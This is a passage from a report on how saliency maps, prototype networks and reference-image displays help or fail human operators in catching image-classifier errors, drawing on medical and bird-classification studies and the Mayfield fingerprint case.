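marked region = max(0, Σ weight of map k × map k)

Finally, the software enlarges this grid to the size of the picture and lays it on top, usually coloured on a scale from blue to red.

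An invented example shows what gets lost. It has two feature maps of four cells each, the first weighted 0.5 and the second −0.2.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top left lights up. The top right counted against the label, but it looks as blank to the operator as the bottom right, which didn't count either way. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the gradients and marks the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the label. An operator looking for reasons to reject a result might learn more from that version.

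A slower way than Grad-CAM to find the important regions is to cover one patch of the picture at a time and record how far the score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,510 pictures and found a rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean complete agreement on which patches matter most. That is weak agreement, though the other methods they tested had lower correlations with the covering method, between 0.17 and 0.22.

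### Why the map shows where but not what

A bright patch amidships could mean that the network responded to a crane, a mast, a shadow or the spacing between them. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When their network labels a picture "tiger cat", the map covers the cat but is too coarse to show why the network chose that kind of cat. They therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which traces fine detail, and the resulting picture highlighted the stripes and pointed ears.

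Operators usually have to decide between similar candidates, and an ordinary map doesn't help with that choice. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Most maps are useful only for the first. If a frigate and a destroyer both have a gun near the bow, a map for either class may mark the gun, even though it doesn't help tell them apart. Elisha and colleagues favour maps made for a specific pair of classes. They test such a map by blacking out the marked regions in steps and measuring how the gap between the two classes' probabilities changes.

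A map in a sensible place is not evidence that the label is right either. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and the network then gave "airliner" a probability of more than 99.99 per cent. Grad-CAM could still draw a well-placed map for "boxer", the dog's breed, although the probability of that label had fallen to almost zero. They also examined pictures that the network had mislabelled and found that the maps made the mistakes "seem justifiable". Such a map helps a researcher understand a mistake, but it might lead an operator to accept one.

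Strange maps are hard to interpret too. Stramandinoli and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that counted aircraft engines in satellite pictures. Many maps marked the wings, tail and engines, but some marked a single wing, and others marked the edge of the picture and little of the aircraft. An operator who sees a patch at the edge can't tell whether the network used the background or Grad-CAM produced a poor map. The uncertainty was greater here because the researchers built the network as a stand-in, to show how a developer could explain a system whose inner workings are inaccessible. A map of the stand-in may not match what the original system used.

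### Randomisation checks

If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

One test replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the result and working back towards the picture. After each step, the map was redrawn and compared with the original. The other test trained a new network on pictures whose labels had been shuffled. This network could memorise the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Its map should look different from the map for a network trained on correct labels.

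Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did a simple map of the gradients at each pixel. Guided backpropagation failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM, which had shown the stripes and ears. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without learning anything about them. An outline of a cat includes its stripes and ears, so it can look like a good explanation of "tiger cat" whatever the network has learned.

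The maps from some other methods changed numerically, because areas that had counted for a label now counted against it, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after several layers had become random. These methods multiply the gradients by the picture, so the picture remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues therefore warn against judging maps by eye.

The failures cast doubt on an earlier experiment with people. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown 54 online workers maps from two networks, one more accurate than the other, for pictures that both had labelled correctly. The workers tended to rate the more accurate network as more reliable, with an average score of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. But these were the combined kind of map, which later failed the checks. The workers may have responded to differences in how the networks were built rather than in what they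 had learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of such checks depends on the test pictures. When its experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the object that mattered, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The objection is reasonable, because a picture with one object on a plain background leaves a method little else to mark. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map for a network looks like. A method that fails the 2018 checks may therefore still work for some tasks. Passing them shows only that a method's maps depend on the network, not that the maps help anyone catch a mistake.

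### Chest x-rays at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether maps can identify individual errors. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a newer design that divides the picture into patches) on x-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both networks on 25,554 other x-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi that they treated as one site. Each pairing of an x-ray with a condition, such as an enlarged heart, counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network. Depending on the network and site, 47 to 66 per cent of the conditions that the networks reported were false alarms.

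Radiologists outlined the abnormality in 520 cases from Stanford. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline in 57.5 per cent of these cases for the convolutional network and 38.1 per cent for the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8 per cent of the time. A brightest point outside the outline could mean that the map misrepresented what the network relied on, or that the network relied on something other than the abnormality.

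To see whether a map could warn of a false alarm, the researchers measured how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of the map's brightness inside the chest / share of the picture that the chest covers

Enrichment is the share of the map's brightness that lies in the chest, divided by the share of the picture that the chest covers. If 75 per cent of the brightness lies in a chest that covers half the picture, enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the picture scores 1, and one centred on a corner label would score less. If wrong results came from evidence outside the chest, they should have lower enrichment than correct ones.

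Enrichment mostly did not distinguish correct results from wrong ones. The convolutional network's typical enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for correct and wrong results alike. For that network at the NIH, a randomly chosen correct result had higher enrichment than a randomly chosen wrong one 48% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The correct result had higher confidence, meaning the distance between the network's score and the threshold for reporting a condition, 65% of the time.

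The researchers also used NIH data to build a warning system based on confidence, and tested it at all three sites with and without enrichment. For reported conditions, enrichment never raised the figure by more than 0.005, and the margins of error rule out a gain above 0.011. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, it lowered the figure by 0.023. Among NIH results with equal confidence, those with maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi, concentrated maps tended to go with correct results, so a rule learned from the NIH data was misleading there. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from differences in which conditions the network reported at each hospital.

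Confidence was also better than map concentration for choosing which results to keep. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the conditions the convolutional network reported were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that share to 42.1 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for the half with the most concentrated maps.

The mathematics of this network helps to explain why the map added so little. The network averages each feature map over the whole picture and then adds the averages together with fixed weights. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values and rescales the map, this means that:

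sum of the map over all cells = number of cells × (class score − a constant)

The map therefore distributes the score across the image without adding a new measurement. The evidence behind a confident false alarm usually lies in the chest, as it does for real disease, so the location of the bright areas usually doesn't distinguish the two. The transformer works differently but gave much the same result. Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test for both networks, so its maps did depend on what the networks had learned, but they still failed to identify errors.

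Enrichment is a crude summary of a map, though, because it counts both sides equally as "chest". A radiologist would notice a map that marked the left lung when the software reported a collapsed right one. Fewer than 3 per cent of the conditions that the convolutional network reported had an enrichment below 1, so the network seldom relied mainly on the background, and the study shows little about how well a map would expose one that did. After adjusting the warning system with labelled cases from the new hospitals, the researchers also found some useful information about missed conditions, with gains of 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and new site. No radiologists used the maps to make decisions in this study.

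### What doctors do with the maps

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the software's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked under the three conditions one after another, so practice may explain part of the overall rise. The averages don't show what happened when the software was wrong.

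Jabbour and colleagues tested that situation in a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Clinicians judged descriptions of patients with help from software, and some saw image explanations from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Chapagai and colleagues report that the explanations did not offset the harm caused by a biased model. This counts heavily against the argument for marked regions, because they should expose a biased model. Clinicians may have overlooked the odd regions, or noticed them and trusted the answer anyway.

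*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* seems to contradict this, but its participants received only correct advice. An explanation that made people accept all advice would also raise accuracy in such a test. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects and recommend testing it.

Doctors' opinions of the maps are more favourable than the measurements. In a survey covered by the systematic review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and ease of understanding. In another study from the review, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to one of three kinds of explanation. Two marked regions of the picture, and the third showed an altered version that would have received a different label. People shown altered pictures scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than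 those shown marked regions. Neither result shows whether people rejected more errors, and high trust is a drawback if the map looks equally convincing beside a wrong result.

### Faults that show up across many pictures

Maps have a better record with developers, who can examine hundreds of them at once. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search engine. It did well on other photographs from the same search engine but got only 82 per cent right on a separate test. The Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training photographs and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. When they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total number of photographs the same, accuracy rose to 90 per cent.

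This is one example, chosen by the people who invented the method. Counting the men and women in the training photographs, or comparing the error rates for each, would have revealed the same fault. But somebody has to think of running those checks, while a map can suggest a cause that nobody had suspected.

Developers also have an advantage over an operator who sees one map at a time, because they can compare many maps. Suppose a network relies on a corner label in 5 per cent of pictures. A developer who looks through 1,000 maps should find about 50 with a bright corner, too many to dismiss as a quirk of the method. The developer can then blank out the label in those pictures and see whether the scores fall. An operator might see one such map in a day, with no time to experiment and no way of knowing whether the bright corner matters.

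Some systematic faults leave no obvious sign in the maps. The convolutional network's detection rate for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4 per cent at the NIH to 0.8 per cent at Stanford. The network still ranked patients fairly well by how likely they were to have oedema, but the threshold that Chapagai and colleagues had set with NIH pictures was wrong for Stanford. They found this by comparing the results with radiologists' labels. The maps also changed between hospitals, but not in a consistent direction, so the change alone didn't show whether the results had become less reliable.

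When developers find a fault through maps, operators can benefit without interpreting the maps themselves. For instance, if developers warned that the software is unreliable on pictures from portable machines, a radiologist would know to check all results from those pictures more carefully, even when the map looked normal.

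## The case for showing reference images beside the query

When the system shows a picture of a known frigate beside the radar image, the operator can compare the two and judge whether they show the same kind of ship. If the system instead marks part of the image with a bright patch, the operator has to work out what the software found there.

Comparing a query with reference images takes no knowledge of neural networks, and many experts already work this way. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) point out that radiologists compare suspected tumours with typical images of tumours. Reference images also contain details that no list of features would include, such as the exact curve of an ear or the gap between two masts. They can expose mistakes in the reference set too, because an operator who sees a tanker filed under "frigate" has good reason to distrust the match.

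People can usefully compare pictures of things they know almost nothing about. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, had 98 native English speakers check software that read handwritten digits in Kannada, a script of southern India. After a short introduction to the digits, participants saw each query beside three reference digits and rated how far they agreed with the software on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who saw ordinary nearest neighbours, ratings averaged 4.35 when the software was right and 2.83 when it was wrong. They could to some extent tell correct readings from incorrect ones in a script they couldn't read, but the study had no group without references, so it doesn't show how much the pictures helped.

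In a face search, the operator has to compare the query with each candidate's stored picture anyway. In classification, the result is a class, so the developer has to choose which of perhaps hundreds of pictures should represent it. The screen can show pictures that determined the result, image parts that a network learned to use for comparison, or similar pictures found afterwards by a separate search. These can look alike to the operator, but they differ in how faithfully they reflect the way the system reached its result.

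### Neighbours that decide the label

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the labelled pictures most similar to the query and chooses the most common label among them. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built one for photographs of 200 bird species and another for ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects and animals. A neural network turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, and the software compares the query's numbers with those of every labelled picture to find the 20 closest. Its confidence is the share of those 20 that have the chosen label.

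Classifying by nearest neighbours reduces accuracy only slightly. The nearest-neighbour classifier named 85.5 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 85.8 per cent for an ordinary network that used the same internal representation. On ImageNet the figures were 74.8 and 76.1 per cent.

The neighbours are a faithful explanation because they determined the label. If enough of them were removed from the reference set, the label would change. But the screen in this study showed at most five, all from the winning class. Suppose a ship's 20 nearest neighbours are eight frigates, seven destroyers and five auxiliaries. The software reports "frigate" with 40 per cent confidence and displays five frigates. Every picture on the screen counted towards the result, but the operator can't see that 12 of the 20 votes went to other classes.

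The neighbours also don't show why the network placed them close to the query. In one example, the classifier labelled an ibex (a wild goat) as a parachute because the reference pictures had similar clouds in a blue sky. The display works well in this case because anyone who sees a goat beside five parachutes will reject the label. It is much less useful when the wrong class looks like the right one.

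### Prototypes that a network learns

ProtoPNet, the network that Chen and colleagues designed, compares parts of a picture instead of the whole. It divides the query into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also has ten prototypes for each class, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species. For each prototype, the network finds the closest patch in the query and converts the distance d into a similarity:

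similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A d² of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, while a d² of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The network then multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results for each class. In one example, a red-bellied woodpecker's head matched one prototype of its species with a similarity of 6.5, and its wing matched another with a similarity of 4.4.

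During training, the software first adjusts the network and prototypes together so that each training picture has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and no patches close to prototypes of other classes. It then moves each prototype onto the nearest real patch from a training picture of the same class, so that the screen can display that patch. Finally, it adjusts the weights. Developers don't have to label bird parts, as they do for a concept bottleneck model. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same design, and with two older designs it was slightly more accurate.

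Chen and colleagues stress that the prototypes take part in the calculation, so they are not a story made up afterwards. This is true of all the prototypes together, but an operator sees only the few with the highest similarities. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show with an invented example how misleading a partial list can be. Their network has five prototypes and separates emperor penguins from royal penguins:

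| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in picture A | Similarity in picture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Total for royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

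The royal beak prototype has the highest similarity in both pictures, but the network labels picture A a royal penguin and picture B an emperor. If the screen displayed only that prototype, the explanation would be the same for both labels.

Soria and colleagues then calculated how many prototypes, starting with the most similar, a display would need to guarantee the label. The average was about 239 for birds and 25 for cars. It was below ten, the number the original display allows, only for handwritten digits. This standard is very strict because the guarantee has to hold for every combination of the remaining similarities, including those that no real picture would produce. A shorter list may be good enough in practice, but the developer should test that. The calculation could also help flag wrong labels, since they needed more prototypes than correct ones (352 compared with 217 for birds).

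The network's similarity scores can also differ from the operator's judgment. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to rate how alike the matched parts looked in ProtoPNet and in ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks for a prototype at each branch. The correlation between people's ratings and ProtoTree's scores was 0.06, or practically none. ProtoPNet's scores showed no significant correlation either, although they are hard to compare from one picture to another. If a match shown as strong looks poor to the operator, they can't tell whether the network has made a mistake or used a resemblance that people don't notice.

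The display also doesn't show whether two wings matched because of their colour, stripes or outline. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a method for explaining the prototypes themselves, which would give the operator a second explanation to read.

### Similar images that a search adds afterwards

A developer can add reference images to an ordinary classifier without changing it. After the network produces a label, a separate search finds the training pictures whose internal representations are closest to the query's. A nearest-neighbour classifier does the same calculation, but here the pictures don't affect the label.

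Fetched reference images are faithful to the network only in that they show which images it represents as similar. The network does not base its decision on them. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen therefore distinguish the neighbours used in their own method from fetched ones.

The pictures may still be useful, because an operator deciding whether a ship is a frigate benefits from a good picture of one, however the software found the picture. But a caption such as "identified because of these examples" would mislead the operator into judging how well founded the label is by the quality of the examples.

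### Pairing parts of the query with parts of the reference

When the system shows whole reference pictures, the operator has to find the relevant details. Visual correspondence methods help by drawing boxes around matching parts of the query and each reference, such as the beaks of two birds.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested two such methods. Both start with the query's 50 nearest neighbours and divide every picture into 49 patches. EMD-Corr is named after the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another. The method measures how similar all possible pairs of patches are, then finds the best overall matching between the query and the reference. In CHM-Corr, a separate network first finds a counterpart in the reference for each patch of the query, and the software then measures how similar the important pairs are. Each method scores a reference by its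 five best pairs, reorders the 50 references and takes a vote among the top 20.

The boxes on the screen mark the five pairs that determined the new order, so they accurately show the basis for that step, but they don't show how the system chose the first 50 pictures. On birds, EMD-Corr (85.0 per cent) and CHM-Corr (83.3 per cent) were slightly less accurate than the ordinary network. Both did better than it on ImageNet pictures altered to fool classifiers, probably because they could ignore the altered part.

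To test whether the boxes helped people, the researchers recruited about 60 online participants for each display and each set of pictures. Each participant judged 30 results, and half of the results overall were correct. All participants saw the label and the software's confidence.

| Additional help | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 65.5% |
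| Nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| EMD-Corr without boxes | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| CHM-Corr without boxes | 77.6% | 65.7% |

On birds, people did significantly better with either of the two displays that had boxes than with any display that didn't. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people who saw no references did best.

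Two details of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. Each classifier had its own test pictures and made its own mistakes, so some groups may have had easier errors to spot. Just before each decision, everyone also saw sample pictures of the predicted class, three for ImageNet and six for birds. Even the group with no additional help had seen reference images, so the table shows the effect of adding pictures that resemble the query, but not how people would do without any references.

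The bird results look different when correct and wrong labels are counted separately. We calculated the shares for nearest neighbours that are correct, and all values of d' and c, from the published averages.

| Additional help, birds | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96% | 67% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
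| CHM-Corr with boxes | 86% | 47% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

Seeing nearest neighbours mainly made people more willing to accept results. This group's sensitivity was no lower than that of the other groups, but it accepted two thirds of the errors. The CHM-Corr group accepted fewer than half of the errors, but also rejected more correct results. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that boxes on irrelevant background may have made people doubt the software, and that the CHM-Corr references were more varied. When a flycatcher was given a wrong label, all three people who saw CHM-Corr's references rejected it, while all four who saw plain neighbours accepted it.

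The researchers also calculated how accurate the results would be if the software decided the cases it was most confident about and people decided the rest. On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy from 85.8 per cent for the software alone to 87.9 per cent. The gain was 2.5 points whether people had CHM-Corr or no additional help, so it came from dividing the work and not from the references. On birds, the average gain was only 0.02 points, with accuracy rising 0.8 points with CHM-Corr and falling 0.7 with plain nearest neighbours.

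### How often people believe explanations of wrong results

Kim and colleagues designed HIVE to compare different kinds of explanation on the same tasks. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with an explanation of the software's result and judged whether the result was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

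| Explanation | Correct results believed | Wrong results believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM saliency map | 72% | 67% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% |

ProtoPNet's matched parts helped people somewhat in telling right results from wrong ones, and more than the saliency map did, but people still believed over half of the wrong results. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we have already been told. The experiment doesn't prove that the explanations caused the belief, because it had no group that went without explanations. The species names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge.

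In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy. When the software's own answer was right, participants chose correctly 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree and 71.2 per cent with the saliency map. When the software was wrong, accuracy with the saliency map fell to 26.4 per cent. The researchers did not report results for the prototype methods when the software was wrong, which is when an operator most needs help.

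Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE treats prototypes unfairly because it sorts them by class and hides their similarity scores, although many of these networks do not reach their results that way. They also object that it asks for detailed ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ widely. These objections weaken the finding about similarity more than the finding about belief, which came from a simple judgement of right or wrong. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because trial participants found the full versions overwhelming, and an operator short of time would have the same difficulty.

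Participants wanted explanations regardless of how well they performed with them. On average, they would choose a system without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. Buyers may therefore choose a less accurate system for its explanations, even if those explanations don't help them catch more errors.

### Why five examples of the wrong class look convincing

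When a classifier confuses two similar species, a search within the wrong species returns the images that look most like the query, so the person checking the result sees the best available evidence for the wrong answer.

In *PCNN* (short for "probable-class nearest neighbors"), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a seabird that the software wrongly labelled a Caspian tern. Beside several real Caspian terns, the bird looked like another of the same species, and people tended to accept the label because they didn't know how closely other species resemble Caspian terns. *PCNN* proposes showing one picture from each of the most probable classes, the one closest to the query, so that the operator also sees other species the bird might be.

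The right species is usually among these candidates. The best bird classifier in the study ranked it first only 85.8 per cent of the time, but had it among the ten most probable classes 98.6 per cent of the time.

The software can use the same pictures to correct itself. A second network, the comparator, looks at the query and one reference picture and estimates whether they show the same class. The software multiplies this score by the classifier's original confidence:

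new score = classifier's confidence × comparator's score

Suppose the classifier gives "frigate" a confidence of 0.50 and "destroyer" 0.40. If the comparator gives the nearest frigate a score of 0.30 and the nearest destroyer 0.80, the new scores are 0.15 and 0.32, and "destroyer" moves to the top. In this system, the reference pictures help decide the final label, though they don't explain the classifier's original confidence.

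This raised accuracy on birds from 85.8 to 88.6 per cent for the best classifier and by about 11 points for three weaker ones. The gains were smaller for cars (1.3 to 3.0 points) and dogs (at most 1.0 point). With ten reference pictures per query, the system took about seven times as long as the classifier alone.

The comparator needed special training on pairs of similar-looking classes. When the researchers reordered the labels by plain similarity in the classifier's own representation, accuracy on birds dropped to 60.2 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent when they used the comparator's scores alone. This helps explain why ordinary nearest neighbours mislead people, since the representation that selects them is poor at separating the leading candidates.

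### What the rivals do for people

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested the display on 60 people at their own university. Each person judged 30 bird labels from a set in which half were wrong. Thirty-three people saw examples of only the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one example of each of the five species the system ranked highest. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

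| References shown | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 91% | 78% | 0.58 | −1.05 |
| Five leading species | 80% | 51% | 0.82 | −0.43 |

Overall accuracy rose from 54.6 to 64.6 per cent. Most of the change was in response bias, because seeing the alternatives made people more reluctant to accept any label. Sensitivity also seems to have risen, but the groups were too small to measure this precisely.

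Whether the display would be an improvement in daily use depends on how often the software is wrong. In the experiment, it was wrong half the time. The system that produced the labels is normally right about 886 times in 1,000. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, the results would be as follows:

| References shown | Errors caught, of 114 | Correct results refused, of 886 | Correct decisions overall |
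|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 25 | 80 | 83% |
| Five leading species | 56 | 179 | 76% |

The display with rivals catches more than twice as many errors but lowers overall accuracy, and someone who accepted every label would be more accurate than either group, at 89 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because people might become less suspicious once they noticed how seldom the software was wrong, but they illustrate the trade-off a developer faces. Catching 31 more errors may justify 99 extra refusals if a refusal only means that a colleague takes a second look, but it may not if a refusal means that a patient has an unnecessary biopsy.

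### Typical examples instead of close ones

Ford and Keane propose showing typical members of the predicted class instead of the members closest to the query. The closest members tend to share whatever is odd about the query, so they hide the mismatch between the query and the class. A typical member should make that mismatch easier to see.

Their method, Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection, first identifies the regions of a digit that matter for each class. It uses LIME, which covers parts of a picture to see how the result changes, and SAGE, which estimates how much each region contributes across many pictures. It then builds a typical image of the class by taking the median brightness of each pixel over all training pictures. Finally, it ranks the training pictures by how far they differ from the typical image in the important regions:

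mismatch = sum over regions of (candidate − typical image)²

The system shows the three pictures with the lowest mismatch. The formula doesn't include the query, so it favours clear examples of the class over close matches to this digit. In a test on 100 results, the chosen pictures were further from the query than ordinary neighbours but closer to the typical image.

In the Kannada experiment, half of the 36 results were wrong. People who saw typical examples gave wrong results an average rating of 2.49, compared with 2.83 for those who saw ordinary neighbours. The two groups rated correct results almost identically (4.33 and 4.35). The group that saw typical examples judged 70 per cent of results correctly, compared with 65 per cent for the other group, and took 12.9 seconds per result instead of 15.7. So, unlike the display with rivals, typical examples helped people doubt the errors without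 making them doubt the correct results.

The test was easy, though. The digits were clean, centred and all seen from the same direction, so a median image makes sense. The median of a hundred radar pictures of frigates at different angles would be a blur. Participants performed better with typical examples but did not find them more helpful or trust the software more, which is another reason not to choose a display by asking people which one they like.

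### What the operator already knows

Reference images seem to help most when people don't know the classes. On ImageNet, where most people already know classes such as toasters, the group without extra pictures did best. Few people can tell one flycatcher from another, and the paired patches helped them on the bird images. The same may apply to operators. A trainee may need a reference picture to learn what a class of ship looks like, while an experienced operator can recall the class and needs the picture only to check a detail.

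Medical research can test this more directly, because the participants differ in training. A good experiment keeps the software the same and changes only what people see. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review, lists one by Tschandl and colleagues from 2020 that compared three displays: a probability for each diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy, and images of similar lesions. Similar images leave the doctor with more work than a list of probabilities, which already ranks the possible diagnoses. The doctor has to know which resemblances matter, since two lesions can share a colour and a size but differ in the border that decides the diagnosis.

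Specialists can also benefit from explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest x-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of diseased x-rays they caught and the share of healthy ones they cleared, was 79.1 per cent with unexplained results and 83.8 per cent with explained ones. They caught 90.4 per cent of the diseased x-rays either way, so the gain came from healthy x-rays, of which they cleared roughly 77 per cent instead of 68. The experiment only compared explained results with unexplained ones, so it isn't evidence for reference images over marked regions. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a benefit for doctors with less relevant training, but the title restricts this to correct advice. Neither finding shows how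 a less experienced doctor would react to a convincing set of reference images for the wrong disease.

The importance of a difference between the query and the reference also depends on the kind of picture. Two birds of the same species can differ in age, sex, plumage and pose, so a difference from the reference may mean nothing, and an operator needs to know how much variation is normal within the class. In a face search, both pictures are supposed to show the same person, so a difference in a permanent feature, such as the shape of an ear, matters much more. In radar, a difference may come only from the viewing angle, so the display would have to turn each reference to match the ship, as with the wire-frame models that naval operators used.

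### Which references to show

For a classifier, a sensible display would include a typical member of the predicted class, the member closest to the query, and the closest member of the leading rival class. The typical image helps the operator notice when the query doesn't belong, the closest member shows whether an odd feature also occurs within the class, and the rival is the best available counterexample. Ford and Keane tested typical examples, and Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested rivals, but neither study combined the two, so a developer would have to test the combination.

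The rival reference image should be the one the operator is most likely to confuse with the query. A comparator trained on similar classes should be better at finding it than the classifier's own representation. The rival can come only from classes still under consideration, so the operator would also need a way to call up classes the software has already excluded.

Boxes around matching parts are worth adding when the classes are unfamiliar. But the correspondence displays box the pairs that match best, which are the parts least likely to reveal a mistake. A box around the largest difference between the query and the predicted class could be more useful to the person checking, particularly if the rival class matches the query there. The software would have to ignore differences caused only by angle, lighting or poor image quality.

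In a face search, the other candidates can serve as counterexamples. A reviewer who sees only the top candidate has the same problem as the people who saw only Caspian terns, because the face may look convincing until the reviewer sees another that looks just as similar. How many candidates a reviewer can compare carefully is a separate question.

A counterexample is most worth including when accepting a wrong result does serious harm and refusing a correct one does little. This is true of a police lead that could end in an arrest, provided that refusing it leads to more investigation. Before adopting the display, a buyer should measure both kinds of error in a trial where the software is wrong as often as it is in daily use. A trial with equal numbers of correct and wrong results could make counterexamples look more helpful than they are.

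## The case for withholding ranks and scores until the operator has judged

Researchers who study bias in forensic science would withhold ranks and scores until the operator has judged the images. They argue that a check is of little use if the system's result influences what the operator sees. An operator who knows that the software ranked a candidate first, with a score of 98, may look harder for similarities, find some and agree. That agreement is then taken as a second piece of evidence, even though it partly depends on the software's result.

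The idea comes mostly from fingerprint work, where one well-documented mistake shows how much a candidate's print can change an expert's reading of a mark.

### The Mayfield error

After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a detonator bag and sent photographs of it to the FBI. According to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, the FBI's first computer search found no exact match, and a second returned 20 candidates. On 19 March an FBI examiner decided the fingerprint came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two other FBI examiners agreed, as did an expert the court later appointed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. Two weeks later Spanish police identified the source as Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and the FBI released Mayfield and apologised.

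The Office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Justice, which oversees the FBI, investigated the case. Its report, *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), compares the features that examiners used to identify Mayfield with those they later used to identify Daoud. Most of these features are points where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two.

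Before he saw any candidate, the first examiner had marked seven points in the Madrid mark for the computer to search with. After the comparison, he charted 15 points that the mark shared with Mayfield's print. Other examiners used ten of these again to identify Daoud, whose finger was unusually similar to Mayfield's. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. None of them was among the original seven, and all lay in blurred or ambiguous places. Two were at the outer edge of the mark, where the examiner thought a ridge ended, although it continued on the finger beyond the part that had touched the bag.

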